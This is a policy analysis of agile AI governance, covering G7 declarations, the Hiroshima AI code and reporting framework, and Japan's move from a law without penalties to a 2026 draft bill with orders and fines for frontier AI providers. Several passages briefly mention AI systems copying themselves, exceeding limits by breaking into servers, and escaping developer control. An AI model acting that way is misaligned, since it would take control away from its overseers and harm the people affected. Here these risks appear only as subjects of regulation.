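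Two of the 59 paragraphs in the G7 (2023) ministers' declaration are about agile governance. In the main one, the ministers "acknowledge the need for agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance and legal frameworks". They say the frameworks should put democracy, human rights, due process and the rule of law into practice while letting society benefit from innovation.

METI presented this as a stronger result, writing in its account of the meeting that participants "agreed with" innovation-friendly governance, "also known as the 'five principles of agile governance'". The ministers' declaration does not use that name or number the principles. METI's list also makes innovation a fifth principle equal to the rest, whereas the declaration treats it as something to pursue while respecting the other four.

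An ordinary statute, debated in parliament and enforced by a court after a fair hearing, could satisfy all five principles if it left room for innovation, so they do not describe what is distinctive about agile governance. They are more useful as limits on it. A system that relies on guidelines, company software and settlements with prosecutors could bypass parliaments and courts, and the ministers had at least stated that it should not.

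To "acknowledge the need" for something does not oblige anyone to provide it. The statement's next sentence is weaker still, because the ministers acknowledged "the need for a possible common approach". They set no date and gave no organisation the job of developing one.

The same ministers made much more definite commitments on data. Japan had long promoted "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely if privacy and security are protected. At Takasaki the ministers endorsed a new body to work on this idea, aimed to launch the body "in the coming months" and promised to report on the results. By March 2024 it had been set up as a community of experts at the OECD, and the G7 (2024) ministers asked it for regular progress reports. The G7 could therefore build an institution around a Japanese idea when its members wanted one, but it created no such body for agile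 governance, and the ministers did not return to the "possible common approach" in their declarations of December 2025 or May 2026.

The Takasaki declaration's ten paragraphs on AI do not use the word "agile". The ministers wanted AI rules to be "risk-based and forward-looking" and adapted to each use. They also accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". This flexibility was needed to get every member to sign, since the European Union was preparing a binding AI law and Japan was relying on guidelines. It also meant that a member could agree to the whole declaration without changing its policy.

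### The task force's principles

The ministers also mentioned a longer document, *Governance Principles for a Society Based on Cyber-Physical Systems*. A task force of people from G7 countries had presented it two days earlier, at the summit METI held with the World Economic Forum. The task force members took part voluntarily and did not negotiate for their governments.

METI had planned this route. According to its minutes of a study group meeting in late 2022, officials thought a proposal would have more legitimacy and better content if it came from many parties rather than the government alone. The goal was agreement by the G7's ministers. The Forum and Habuka wrote the task force's first draft. The members may have changed it a good deal, but the result resembles METI's model partly because of how it was planned and drafted.

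The task force was worried about "architectural power", the power that comes from designing the systems other people have to live with. People could once stay off the internet, but they will not be able to avoid sensors and software that run a whole city. The task force wanted the rule of law to cover code and algorithms, whether controlled by a government or a company, as well as statutes. It wanted whoever runs these systems to evaluate their effects, listen to the people affected and keep them up to date.

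The task force kept much of METI's design for enforcement. It called for effective sanctions and suggested deferred prosecution agreements as one way to get companies to cooperate. It offered a choice for civil liability between strict liability, which METI had favoured, and a rule under which the company pays unless it can prove it was careful. It said both sanctions and liability should take account of how unpredictable and uncontrollable a system is, which leaves room for something like METI's exception for uncertain events.

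The task force went further than METI's reports in one respect, by proposing a right to legal remedies for people whom a company or public body had excluded from decisions about a system that significantly affects them. If a company designed a delivery-robot service without consulting blind residents who use the same pavements, this right would let them challenge their exclusion before anyone was hurt, whereas under METI's model they could complain or, after an accident, seek compensation.

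The ministers acknowledged the stakeholders' call and recognised "the need to consider the suggestions", but did not adopt any of them. The declaration's five annexes, all of which the ministers endorsed, cover subjects ranging from undersea cables to AI standards but do not include the task force's principles.

### Which parts of METI's design survived

| Element | METI's reports, 2020–2022 | G20 ministers, 2019 | Task force, 2023 | G7 ministers, 2023 |
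|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Binding law states goals, which can change | Innovation-friendly policy with legal certainty | Rule of law, democracy and human rights | The same values, plus due process and innovation |
| Cycle | Two loops, one revising methods and the other goals | "Agile" policy, with no steps | Operators evaluate and update their systems; regulation is "iterative" | "Agile" governance, with no steps |
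| Multi-stakeholder roles | Companies lead the drafting; users and experts take part | Everyone involved "in their respective roles" | Affected people take part, with legal remedies if excluded | "Multi-stakeholder" governance, with no roles assigned |
| Monitoring | Companies supply data; outside checks depend on the trust required | None | Self-evaluation and certification, including of how systems interact | None |
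| Sanctions | Very large fines, with leniency for cooperation | None | Effective sanctions; deferred prosecution as an option | None |
| Liability | Strict liability, with an exception for uncertainty | None | Strict liability or a reversed burden of proof, as options | None |

The comparison is a little unfair to the G20 because its statement came first. In the G7, the task force's document included most of METI's enforcement proposals, but the passage on agile governance that the ministers approved included none.

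The ministers may have left out sanctions and liability because digital ministers often have no authority over criminal law or compensation, and a joint declaration is a poor place to settle the burden of proof. But any minister could recommend the two loops, which can be described in a sentence. For instance, the ministers could have agreed to review a shared goal after two years without promising any penalty. They also left out the revision of goals, the most distinctive part of METI's model.

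A government could therefore cite the Takasaki declaration to support flexible guidelines, but it would have to look to METI's reports or the task force for the penalties meant to accompany them.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7's main work on AI started from a different part of the Takasaki declaration, in which ministers planned further discussions on generative AI. G7 leaders turned this plan into the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October they published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications runs the process's website, so the process is not just a METI project.

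The code lists eleven actions. Developers should test a model for dangers before release, with some help from outsiders, and watch for misuse and accidents afterwards. The dangers include cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers should also publish what the model can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect the model from theft and, where feasible, help users recognise AI-generated content.

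All five Takasaki principles reappear in the introduction to the code, along with others such as fairness. The five applied to systems of governance at Takasaki, but in the code they apply to how companies design and use AI. A company can respect human rights, but it cannot provide democracy or due process as a parliament or court does, so those two principles are weaker in the code.

The code resembles METI's inner loop in that a developer looks for risks, reduces them, releases the model, monitors it and corrects faults. The leaders also provided for something like an outer loop by calling the code a living document that they would review and update when necessary. They promised to develop ways to monitor whether companies followed it, and asked companies to follow it while governments worked on more lasting regulation.

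The code does not set a maximum level of risk for developers. Two companies could test for biological dangers, get the same worrying result and make opposite decisions about release, and each could say it had followed the code.

### Who reports, and what anyone checks

The promised monitoring took more than a year to arrange. Italy's presidency developed a reporting framework in 2024, and the OECD began hosting it in February 2025. Developers fill in a questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers online.

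In April 2025 the OECD published the first answers, from 19 organisations, including seven Japanese companies as well as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in *G7 Digital Ministers Issue Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety* that 31 organisations had answered a revised version by 2 October 2026, again including seven from Japan. The number from outside Japan had doubled from 12 to 24.

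The total is a poor measure of how much of frontier AI the framework covers. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so a missing report from one of them would matter more than a dozen extra reports from firms that build services on other companies' models.

Developers write their own answers, and the framework does not require an outside audit or penalize companies for answering vaguely or not taking part. The questions mainly concern policies and procedures, so a company can say that it tests its models for dangerous abilities without publishing how often the models failed those tests. A reader who compares answers from two different years may learn that the procedure has changed but not whether the model has become safer.

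The published answers still have some value. Customers and governments can compare companies' answers to the same questions, and a company that publishes a false answer may face action under ordinary consumer or securities law. The reports also give national regulators a starting point, especially in countries too small to demand information from a large foreign developer on their own.

But outsiders have to understand the answers to use them. In Montréal in December 2025, G7 ministers encouraged the OECD to provide guidance to help readers "easily understand the published reports" (G7, 2025). The framework had by then been running for ten months. METI had wanted explanations that ordinary people could follow.

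### Whether this amounts to a cycle

The G7 has revised the questionnaire but apparently not the code's eleven actions, which date from October 2023, when the most capable models could do far less on their own. In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the digital ministers commended "the revised Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework" but did not mention any change to the actions (G7, 2026).

The organisers revised the questionnaire after seeing how one round of reporting worked in practice, a reasonable use of the inner loop. About 18 months passed between the first published answers and those under version 2.0. That is quick for an agreement among governments, though slow relative to the pace of AI development.

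The outer loop would require somebody to assess whether the code's actions are still enough. The G7 would need to know whether developers who followed the code had still caused serious incidents, or come close to causing them, and the reports are not designed to show this. The G7 also has not set a date for reviewing the code, whereas the OECD did set one for its recommendation on agile regulation.

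Like the Hiroshima AI Process, Japan's law on online platforms relies on companies' own reports, but under the law a minister reviews them and publishes the results. In the Hiroshima process, the OECD collects and publishes the reports, but no one is assigned to review them, and G7 ministers praise the number of participants. Even the Japanese arrangement could not make Apple or Google give up a profitable practice, so the weaker Hiroshima process seems unlikely to persuade a developer to delay a valuable model.

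The Hiroshima AI Process has some of the parts of a governance cycle: a common set of actions, regular reporting and a form that improves with use. It lacks independent evaluation and a procedure for changing the goals. The G7 therefore does not run a complete cycle covering developers, although a developer may run one internally.

### From adoption to frontier AI, 2024–2026

After Japan's presidency, the G7 paid more attention to getting people to use AI. In October 2024, ministers meeting at Cernobbio in Italy presented a toolkit to help the public sector use AI safely, according to Agence Europe's *G7 countries commit to more ethical use of artificial intelligence*. In June 2025, under Canada's presidency, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity, in which they set up a network of government AI experts and promised to help small firms adopt the technology.

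The Montréal declaration continues in this direction, placing AI under the heading "Artificial Intelligence for Growth". The ministers said the reporting framework provides transparency "through voluntary actions by AI providers", and they valued it for increasing users' trust, which would encourage adoption.

Much of the Takasaki vocabulary had disappeared by then. The words "agile", "due process", "democracy" and "rule of law" do not appear in the Montréal declaration or in the Paris declaration of May 2026. Both declarations mention human rights, but the Paris declaration does so only in connection with children online. The term "multi-stakeholder" remained, as did the language of innovation. In Paris the ministers wanted an "innovation-friendly approach to digital environments" and a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks of AI, phrases close to the G20's 2019 wording.

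The G7 also changed how it described the AI it wanted, from "safe, secure and trustworthy", the usual phrase in 2023, to "secure, responsible and trustworthy" in Montréal and Paris. This may partly reflect American preferences, since the US government had removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute in 2025. The international network of such institutes later dropped the word as well. The new wording does not by itself show a change in policy, and the Paris ministers did list ways in which AI could be dangerous, including faulty design and misuse by people seeking chemical or biological weapons. They also agreed to start discussing how to make different risk assessment methods easier to compare.

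Frontier AI then moved up the agenda quickly. At the Evian summit of 15–17 June 2026, leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the most capable models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The leaders wanted financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about the risks, according to MLex's summary of their statement, *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his foreign counterparts about creating an AI safety organisation (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

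### The chair's statement of October 2026

The digital ministers met again online on 20 October. France, which chaired the meeting, issued a chair's statement, which gives the presidency's account of the discussion and is normally weaker than a declaration adopted by all the ministers. Its content, though, was more serious than in May. According to Akinai, who worked from the Japanese government's provisional translation, the statement covers unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over AI, as well as cyberattacks and help with weapons.

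The ministers discussed managing frontier development across borders, not halting it. They considered steps that developers "could" take at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. Acting before release matters for risks that may be irreversible, because if learning begins only after release, it may come too late. But the chair did not present any of these steps as a requirement or say what result should stop a release.

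The chair also recorded that G7 members needed to coordinate how they understand risks and share information about incidents. They would draw on existing work, including the Hiroshima reporting framework, technical standards bodies and the network of national AI institutes. Cooperation with developers would be voluntary.

The ministers considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's response, including when a serious problem develops fast and affects several policy areas at once, but did not decide to create it. The subject is now split among four G7 channels: digital policy, national cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. A group that could bring them together within days would provide some of the speed that has always been an aim of agile governance. Members would still need to give it information, and perhaps the power to recommend action,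 before an emergency began.

Japan's minister for internal affairs, Hisayuki Fujii, told the meeting that the Hiroshima AI Process should be able to respond nimbly to new risks and technology. This was the closest the reported discussion came to the agile language used at Takasaki, and it concerned the speed of a voluntary process. Akinai thought the outcome suited Japan because building on existing work keeps a framework that Japan launched at the centre, whereas a new institution would start a contest over its design and leadership. Building on existing work also makes it easier to continue voluntary reporting.

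Three weeks later, G7 foreign ministers in Paris warned that criminals and other hostile actors could use AI for cyberattacks and called for governments to emphasize security more in managing the technology, according to the Turkish news site Haberler's *G7 Foreign Ministers in Paris Underline Security in AI Governance* (2026). The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

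## How Japan's AI rules moved from guidelines towards penalties

Japan at first relied on guidelines for companies and a 2025 law without penalties. Eight days after the G7's digital ministers discussed voluntary cooperation with AI developers, a working group in Tokyo began to discuss compulsory duties. By the end of November 2026, the government had outlined a bill that would let it order providers of the most capable AI to improve their safety measures and punish those that refused.

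### From METI's guidelines to a joint set

METI first published its AI governance guidelines in July 2021, the same month as the second Governance Innovation report. In April 2024 METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications replaced them with the AI Guidelines for Business, which are also non-binding.

The new guidelines address the developers who train models and build systems, the providers who turn those systems into services, and the businesses that use the services. All three should follow ten principles, including safety, privacy, transparency and fair competition.

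The part on how a company should govern its AI keeps METI's cycle, which the ministries, like METI, call agile governance. They could not carry over the legal side of METI's model, in which a company's own goals sit above a minimum set by law, because Japan had no such minimum for AI in general. A company could therefore follow the cycle correctly by setting itself an undemanding goal and meeting it.

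The ministries have also revised the guidelines, with a minor update in November 2024 and version 1.1 in March 2025, and they plan another update for March 2027, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Guidelines for Business to Be Updated Next March* (2026). The next version is to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and AI in robots. The draft sorts precautions by role. These include giving an agent only the permissions it needs and being able to stop it when it behaves abnormally. This is a sensible use of the three roles, because a developer can build a stop function but has little control over which of a customer's accounts the agent can open.

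A separate group of experts has been revising the guidelines' list of AI risks since August 2026. The group has moved from a draft list to a draft classification and then to basic principles. The secretariat withheld its explanatory papers from the public at all three meetings, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *Working Group Reviewing AI Risks Moves to Draft Classification* (2026). METI had wanted users and outside experts to help write this kind of guidance, which is hard to do without seeing the drafts.

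### Why the first AI law had no penalties

In July 2024 the government set up a study group to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. It met seven times, heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, and reported in February 2025. In the AI Strategy Council's *Interim Report* (2025), the group cited a 17-country survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents said AI needed regulating. Only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

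The study group nevertheless recommended a light law. It reasoned that penalties make rules effective, but that legislators need time to define exactly what they are forbidding. It also thought Japanese companies were so careful about compliance that a new prohibition might make them abandon useful research. Guidelines are faster and do less harm to innovation, though they depend on companies' goodwill. The group concluded that the state should legislate only where it could not expect voluntary efforts to work. METI's first report had instead started with binding goals and effective penalties, and had used guidelines to fill in the detail.

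The government was also worried that Japan was falling behind. According to the Cabinet Office's slides *On Deliberations in the AI Strategy Expert Panel* (2025), 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI as of 2024, compared with 68.8% in the United States. Private investment in AI that year was about $0.9 billion in Japan and $109.1 billion in the United States. The office called not using AI the greatest risk.

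The study group's report includes a table that matches AI risks to the laws that already deal with them. It lists several statutes each for deepfakes, biased hiring software and faulty self-driving cars, but none for the risk of people losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as a human). The group advised the government to consider whether it needed rules for AI that could seriously endanger life or national security, but did not propose any.

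A year earlier, in a draft for a ruling-party project team, Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024) had described Europe, the United States and China as moving towards legal regulation of frontier models, the most capable ones, and asked whether Japan should do the same. When the government chose a law without penalties, people close to the ruling party had therefore already raised a stricter approach. Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, who are lawyers and academics, all joined the 2026 working group.

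### What the AI Promotion Act lets the government do

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The act created an AI Strategy Headquarters, consisting of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, and required the government to write an AI Basic Plan. Four provisions matter most for companies:

- **Article 7** requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with the measures of national and local government.
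- **Article 13** tells the government to issue a guideline on the proper development and use of AI, in line with international norms.
- **Article 16** tells the government to collect information about AI and to analyse cases in which improper development or use has violated people's rights or interests. The government can then give companies guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures".
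- **Article 2 of the supplementary provisions** tells the government to examine how the act is working as conditions change at home and abroad, and to act if necessary.

None of these carries a penalty. If people complain about sexual images that a chatbot made from their photographs, officials can study the complaints, ask the provider how it filters such requests, and advise it to improve. Under Article 7, the provider must cooperate, but if it does not reply, the act gives officials no way to compel it.

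The study group had seen that the government needed companies' help to learn what they were doing. It expected a statutory duty to influence companies even without penalties. That was plausible for Japanese firms with a reputation to protect at home, but it was a guess about foreign ones.

The agile elements of the law are mostly in the documents issued under it. The Cabinet Office's draft of the Article 13 guideline listed "agile response" as one of four basic policies, along with attention to risk, stakeholder participation and governance over the whole life of an AI system. The act's review clause is a simple version of the outer loop, but it sets no date and does not define what would make a change necessary.

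### A plan written as an "eternal beta"

The government completed the first Basic Plan in December 2025. One of the plan's three principles was "PDCA and agile response" (PDCA stands for plan-do-check-act). The government intended to revise the plan every year for the time being. Under the plan, companies would check and improve AI from development through operation. The state would provide the basic ideas and encourage companies to do this voluntarily.

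The Cabinet Office summarised work on a revision in *Towards Revising the AI Basic Plan* (April 2026). One of its working groups had argued that in the age of AI, the idea of rules without mistakes could become a myth. The group said that in some fields the government should therefore try things first and keep improving them, like an "eternal beta version". Beta software is released unfinished so that programmers can learn from its users. The group called this approach "responsible agile governance".

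It also described a procedure in which the AI Strategy Headquarters would monitor technology and incidents, set a direction and ask each ministry to check its own rules. The ministries would then report back on what they had improved. This is much closer to METI's cycle than the G7's use of the word "agile" is, because it makes the Headquarters responsible for starting a review and the ministries responsible for responding. But the ministries would be judging their own rules, and the procedure was for changing regulations, not for making companies disclose information.

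One member liked the beta approach for its speed but wanted the government to be cautious where life, health or human rights were at risk. Another said the government needed good information about AI because the technology was so uncertain. Programmers learn from a beta version because users report its faults, but for AI, many of those reports would have to come from the providers.

Under the plan, the government would expand the AI Safety Institute, which Japan had set up in February 2024 to develop ways of testing AI. The government wanted to double the institute's staff immediately and used Britain's much larger institute as its benchmark. According to the April paper, the Japanese institute would test whether new frontier models could be misused with serious effects, collect reports of incidents and give technical advice on keeping dangerous products off the market. Some members doubted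 that it had enough staff for everything the government planned for it.

In June 2026, about six months after finishing the first plan, the government published a draft revision that gave more weight to cyberattacks using AI. The government had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, and proposed closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers.

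Six months is fast for a national plan, but the public had less than a week to comment. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, complained that this was too short to collect companies' views, asked for about a month, and said it had made the same complaint about the Article 13 guideline. METI had wanted both rapid cycles and wide participation, but here the government gained speed partly by limiting participation. A small patients' or consumers' group would have found it harder to comment in time than a federation with a policy department.

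The plan still aimed mainly to get AI into use. *The Current State of AI Policy* (2026), which the Cabinet Office presented in July, was mostly about applying AI in industry, robotics and public services, and responding nimbly as the technology advanced.

### The working group of October 2026

The move towards penalties began in October, when the chief cabinet secretary asked for a review of the law because of the risks of high-performance models. The government formed a working group under its AI Strategy Expert Panel and chose George Shishido, who had been vice-chair of METI's study group, to chair the new group. The other six members are the law professor Naoto Ikegai, a computer scientist, two practising lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. Like METI's group, the working group has no member from a consumer organisation or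 a trade union.

Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the first meeting on 28 October that officials could no longer treat the subject as a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation. Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarised the minutes in *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties* (2026). Members said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases and failed in others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory.

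They also pointed out that Article 16 deals with cases in which someone's rights have already been infringed, so it was unclear whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. Investigating the first complaints may be enough for a biased recruitment tool, but if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, officials need the information before there is a victim. The laws for particular industries did not fill this gap, because they mostly govern the use of AI rather than its development and testing.

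Members differed on how far to go. Some raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties, which punish the unsafe conduct itself, where public safety was at stake. Some warned against trying to solve every problem through AI law, and against rules so vague that companies could not tell whether they applied. Members also asked how Japan could enforce its rules against foreign companies, and what to do about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, when their developers are unknown.

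On 9 November Prime Minister Takaichi told a French-hosted conference on AI security that Japan was reviewing the AI Promotion Act and related rules. Two days later the news agency Kyodo reported that the government wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refused to talk to it, and planned to announce the whole reform by the end of the year, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *Japan Considers Penalties for Frontier AI Losing Control* (2026).

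At the second meeting, on 11 November, the secretariat sorted the risks of AI into four groups, by type of risk and by the AI's capability. It saw a strong need for new hard law in only one group, certain specified risks from AI above a certain level of performance. Existing laws and guidelines would handle the other three. The secretariat proposed starting with AI providers, because criminal and industry law already covered much of what users might do wrong. Providers would have to ensure safety and report to the government, which could issue recommendations and, if necessary, orders backed by penalties.

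### What the AI companies asked for

The same day, the working group heard from three Japanese companies, NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, and three American ones, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers that Sakana AI and OpenAI submitted. One of Sakana AI's founders was already listed as a member of the working group's parent panel in November 2025.

Anthropic was the most in favour of regulation. It told the group that voluntary efforts by AI companies were "insufficient", and supported clear rules and government supervision only for developers of the most advanced models, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. It would accept a legal duty to report serious incidents and to file a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy regulators in several countries, and suggested that a company's report to the Hiroshima AI Process should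 count towards its legal duty in Japan.

Google advised against a "rigid approach" and asked Japan not to impose requirements on companies before they release a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to cover cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan, and to fit in with existing reports on cyber incidents. It also wanted the same safety standards for every provider, regardless of size, nationality or whether its models were open-weight.

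SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecoms company SoftBank that develops Japanese language models, was concerned about trade secrets and wanted the state to request only the information it needed. It also argued that rules that did not cover foreign providers and servers would put the whole burden on Japanese companies.

These positions roughly match each company's interests. A developer that already writes regular risk reports loses little if the law requires them of its competitors too. Google's request about incidents would reduce the work of reporting, but it would also deprive the government of information about near misses, which is especially valuable when an accident could be catastrophic. SB Intuitions had a strong case on foreign providers, whatever its motive, because the study group had noted in 2025 that foreign companies supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan.

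### The outline of 18 November

A week after the hearing, the working group circulated an outline of its conclusions. The group gave a new argument for compulsion, which was that some companies had not cooperated with the government's inquiries under Article 16. It did not identify the companies or the inquiries, so outsiders cannot tell whether an important developer had refused to answer or a few small firms had ignored a questionnaire. The study group had expected a duty without a penalty to be enough, but in at least some cases it was not.

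Under the outline, providers would have to take measures to keep their AI safe and report serious harm when it occurred. The government could also demand reports, and could issue recommendations and then orders about safety measures. Breaking an order or a reporting duty would carry penalties. The AI Safety Institute would have a larger role, though the group did not say how large.

The risks are that people misuse AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and that an AI system behaves unexpectedly and seriously disrupts society. The working group thought a general law on all AI risks would be inappropriate. It also wrote that the government did not need to change its basic policy of promoting AI, and that regulating AI development and use as such would be wrong.

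A provider, Japanese or foreign, would be covered if its AI was capable enough to play a central part in causing such harm and if people in Japan used the service to a certain extent. The group did not set a threshold for either test. The European Union and California use the amount of computation used to train a model, but members had pointed out that developers were learning to get the same ability from less computation, so Japan might also need to measure ability directly.

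Companies that only build somebody else's AI into their own products would not automatically have the same duties, because the original provider is better placed to make the AI safe. This should spare a travel agency with a chatbot on its website, for example. The reasoning is weaker if the agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, since it may have no provider whose safety measures it can rely on.

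The working group wanted only "indirect" penalties, which a company would face if it did not comply when the government required a report or told it to take action. The group rejected punishing a company for what it did, or failed to do, in developing or using AI.

The outline matches the companies' requests on consistency with foreign law, protection of trade secrets, avoiding duplicate reporting and equal treatment of foreign providers. The match does not show that the companies dictated these points, since members had called for effective rules on foreign providers two weeks before the hearing. But the outline is weaker than Anthropic's proposal on regular reporting. The government would receive reports after serious harm or when it asked for them, with no risk report every six months, so officials would have to suspect a problem before they could ask about it.

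### The draft bill of 27 November

The government presented the outline of a draft bill on 27 November. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* that the government wanted to complete the bill early and submit it to parliament, and apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

According to Kyodo, as cited in ITHome's *Japan Plans to Revise AI Law* (2026), the safety duty would require providers to make their AI refuse questions that could assist terrorism, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They would also have to prevent it from exceeding its limits, for instance by breaking into another company's servers without anyone intending it to. Users would face no penalties under the bill.

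If officials found a provider's measures inadequate, they would first issue a recommendation. If the provider ignored it, they would issue an order, and only a provider that disobeyed the order would face a penalty.

*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) describes a planned bill under which a company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, and individuals could go to prison for up to a year. The bill would also penalize false reports and let officials inspect a provider's premises and publicly name companies that did not follow a recommendation or an order. The AI Safety Institute would assess a model's capabilities and whether its safeguards were good enough. The bill would go to parliament in the ordinary session of 2027. Faisal did not give a source for the amounts, and ministers can still change them before they submit the bill.

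If a provider releases a model with weak safeguards and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, the provider must report the attack. Officials then examine the safeguards and recommend better ones. If the provider makes the improvements, it pays nothing under this law, however careless it was before the attack. If it refuses, it receives an order, and if it refuses again, it is fined. This process may prevent another attack on a hospital, but it comes too late for an AI system that has already escaped its developer's control or a weapon that cannot be recalled.

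The order could still be useful before an accident, because officials can act when they judge the measures inadequate, without waiting for harm. This is a large improvement on Article 16, but it depends on the AI Safety Institute having access to the model and being able to recognise weak safeguards in advance. The outline of 18 November applies to those who provide services with AI, so the law would probably not cover a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use, even though members had noticed the lack of rules on development and testing.

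### How much of METI's design is left

The safety duty follows METI's idea of setting a goal and leaving the method to the company. A provider has to make its AI refuse to help with an attack, but can choose to do so by training the model, filtering its answers or restricting who can use it. According to Faisal, the bill would also require providers of AI that can carry out cyberattacks to verify their users' identities. This prescribes a method, but a reasonable one, because a request that is a routine security test when a hospital's own engineer makes it may be a crime when a stranger does.

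The bill is also the product of an outer loop. The government tried voluntary cooperation, found that some companies would not answer, and used the act's review clause to reconsider. It had an outline for a stricter law 18 months after parliament passed the first one. The smartphone rules took much longer to replace the failed approach to app stores. As with the app stores, however, company reports did not prompt the change. Companies that refuse to cooperate are unlikely to reveal this in a report, and the working group instead cited growing concern since the start of 2026 about AI-assisted attacks and weapons.

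METI's design and the draft bill both reward companies that cooperate, but METI's did so by reducing very large sanctions for causing harm, whereas the draft bill has no sanction for the harm itself.

| What the provider does | METI's proposals of 2021 | Draft bill of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes good precautions, reports an accident and cooperates | Sanctions waived or greatly reduced | No penalty |
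| Takes poor precautions, then reports and cooperates | Much less leniency | No penalty if it obeys recommendations |
| Withholds information or refuses to improve | Fines large enough to endanger the company | Fine of up to 100 million yen for disobeying an order; prison possible for individuals |

The middle row matters most for prevention. METI's scheme gives a company a financial reason to invest in safety before anything goes wrong. The bill gives it a reason to answer letters and obey orders, but relies on other laws, customers and concern for reputation to discourage earlier carelessness.

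The fine is also very small for the companies the government has in mind. At 100 million yen, it is 100 times the maximum under the 2020 act on online platforms, but a company with yearly sales of 1 trillion yen takes in that much in under an hour. The surcharge under the smartphone act on sales of 100 billion yen would be 200 times as large. If obeying an order meant withdrawing a profitable model for a month, a company that cared only about the fine would pay it rather than obey. The threat of prison could deter managers in Tokyo, but a sentence would be hard to impose on executives in California. Being named for defying a safety order might cost a provider more than the fine, particularly if it sells to banks and government departments.

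Indirect penalties do have advantages. Nobody yet knows exactly which safeguards are adequate for a frontier model, and by issuing an order, officials tell a company what they expect before they punish it. The company also has less reason to hide an accident. The working group could have kept these benefits and still proposed direct penalties for extreme cases, such as releasing a model after tests had shown that it would help someone make a biological weapon. Its members had mentioned direct penalties at the first meeting.

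The government is preparing duties for a handful of AI providers, but the rest of its AI policy is moving towards deregulation. It is planning the review of existing rules that Ziegler reported, so that people can use AI more widely. The two efforts are compatible, and METI had called for both. But companies across the economy will push for deregulation, while few people in Japan are organised to push for strict rules on frontier models.

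### Who pays when an AI agent causes a loss

The draft bill would not provide for compensation. METI had wanted strict liability, and the Basic Plan of December 2025 made it the lead ministry in examining who should be liable for accidents involving AI.

The panel that took up AI agents on 24 November is now working on this question. Shishido also chairs this 12-member panel, so he is leading the work on both penalties and compensation. Jiji reported in *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026) that it is unclear under current law whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible if an agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking. Shiozaki told the panel he wanted to avoid a "vacuum of responsibility".

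Unwanted purchases suit gradual learning because they will be common, cheap and usually reversible. An attack on a hospital raises harder questions, including whether a provider should pay for a crime that its model made easier and whether any insurer would cover it. The panel hopes to report in June 2027 at the earliest. Parliament's ordinary session usually runs for 150 days from January, so members may have to vote on the penalties before they know who will compensate the victims.

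## Whether the cycle can keep up with frontier AI

METI's governance cycle depends on people being able to observe harm, correct errors, rely on what companies report and change goals that no longer fit. Delivery robots meet these conditions fairly well, but frontier AI meets each only in part. The events of 2026 give a good idea of where the gaps are.

### How far AI advances during one revision

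The authority to change a goal helps little if the change comes too late. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many AI tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it calculated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Multiplying that rate by the time a Japanese revision takes gives a rough idea of how much the best models improve during it.

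| Period | Length | Rise in the best score at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting of the 2026 working group to the outline of the bill | 1 month | about 1 |
| First AI Basic Plan to the draft revision | 6 months | 7 |
| Passage of the AI Promotion Act to the outline of the bill | 18 months | 21 |
| Passage of the act to passage of the amendment, if parliament votes in June 2027 | 25 months | about 29 |

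On this trend, the best models scored about 21 points higher when officials outlined the amendment than when parliament passed the act. By comparison, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it set a record only 5 points above the previous best, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November.

The 21 points are on an index of general ability, and are not a percentage or a measure of danger. The index does not cover how well a model's safeguards work or whether the model stays within its instructions. A model might gain a dangerous skill with a one-point rise, then gain nothing a criminal could use over the next ten points.

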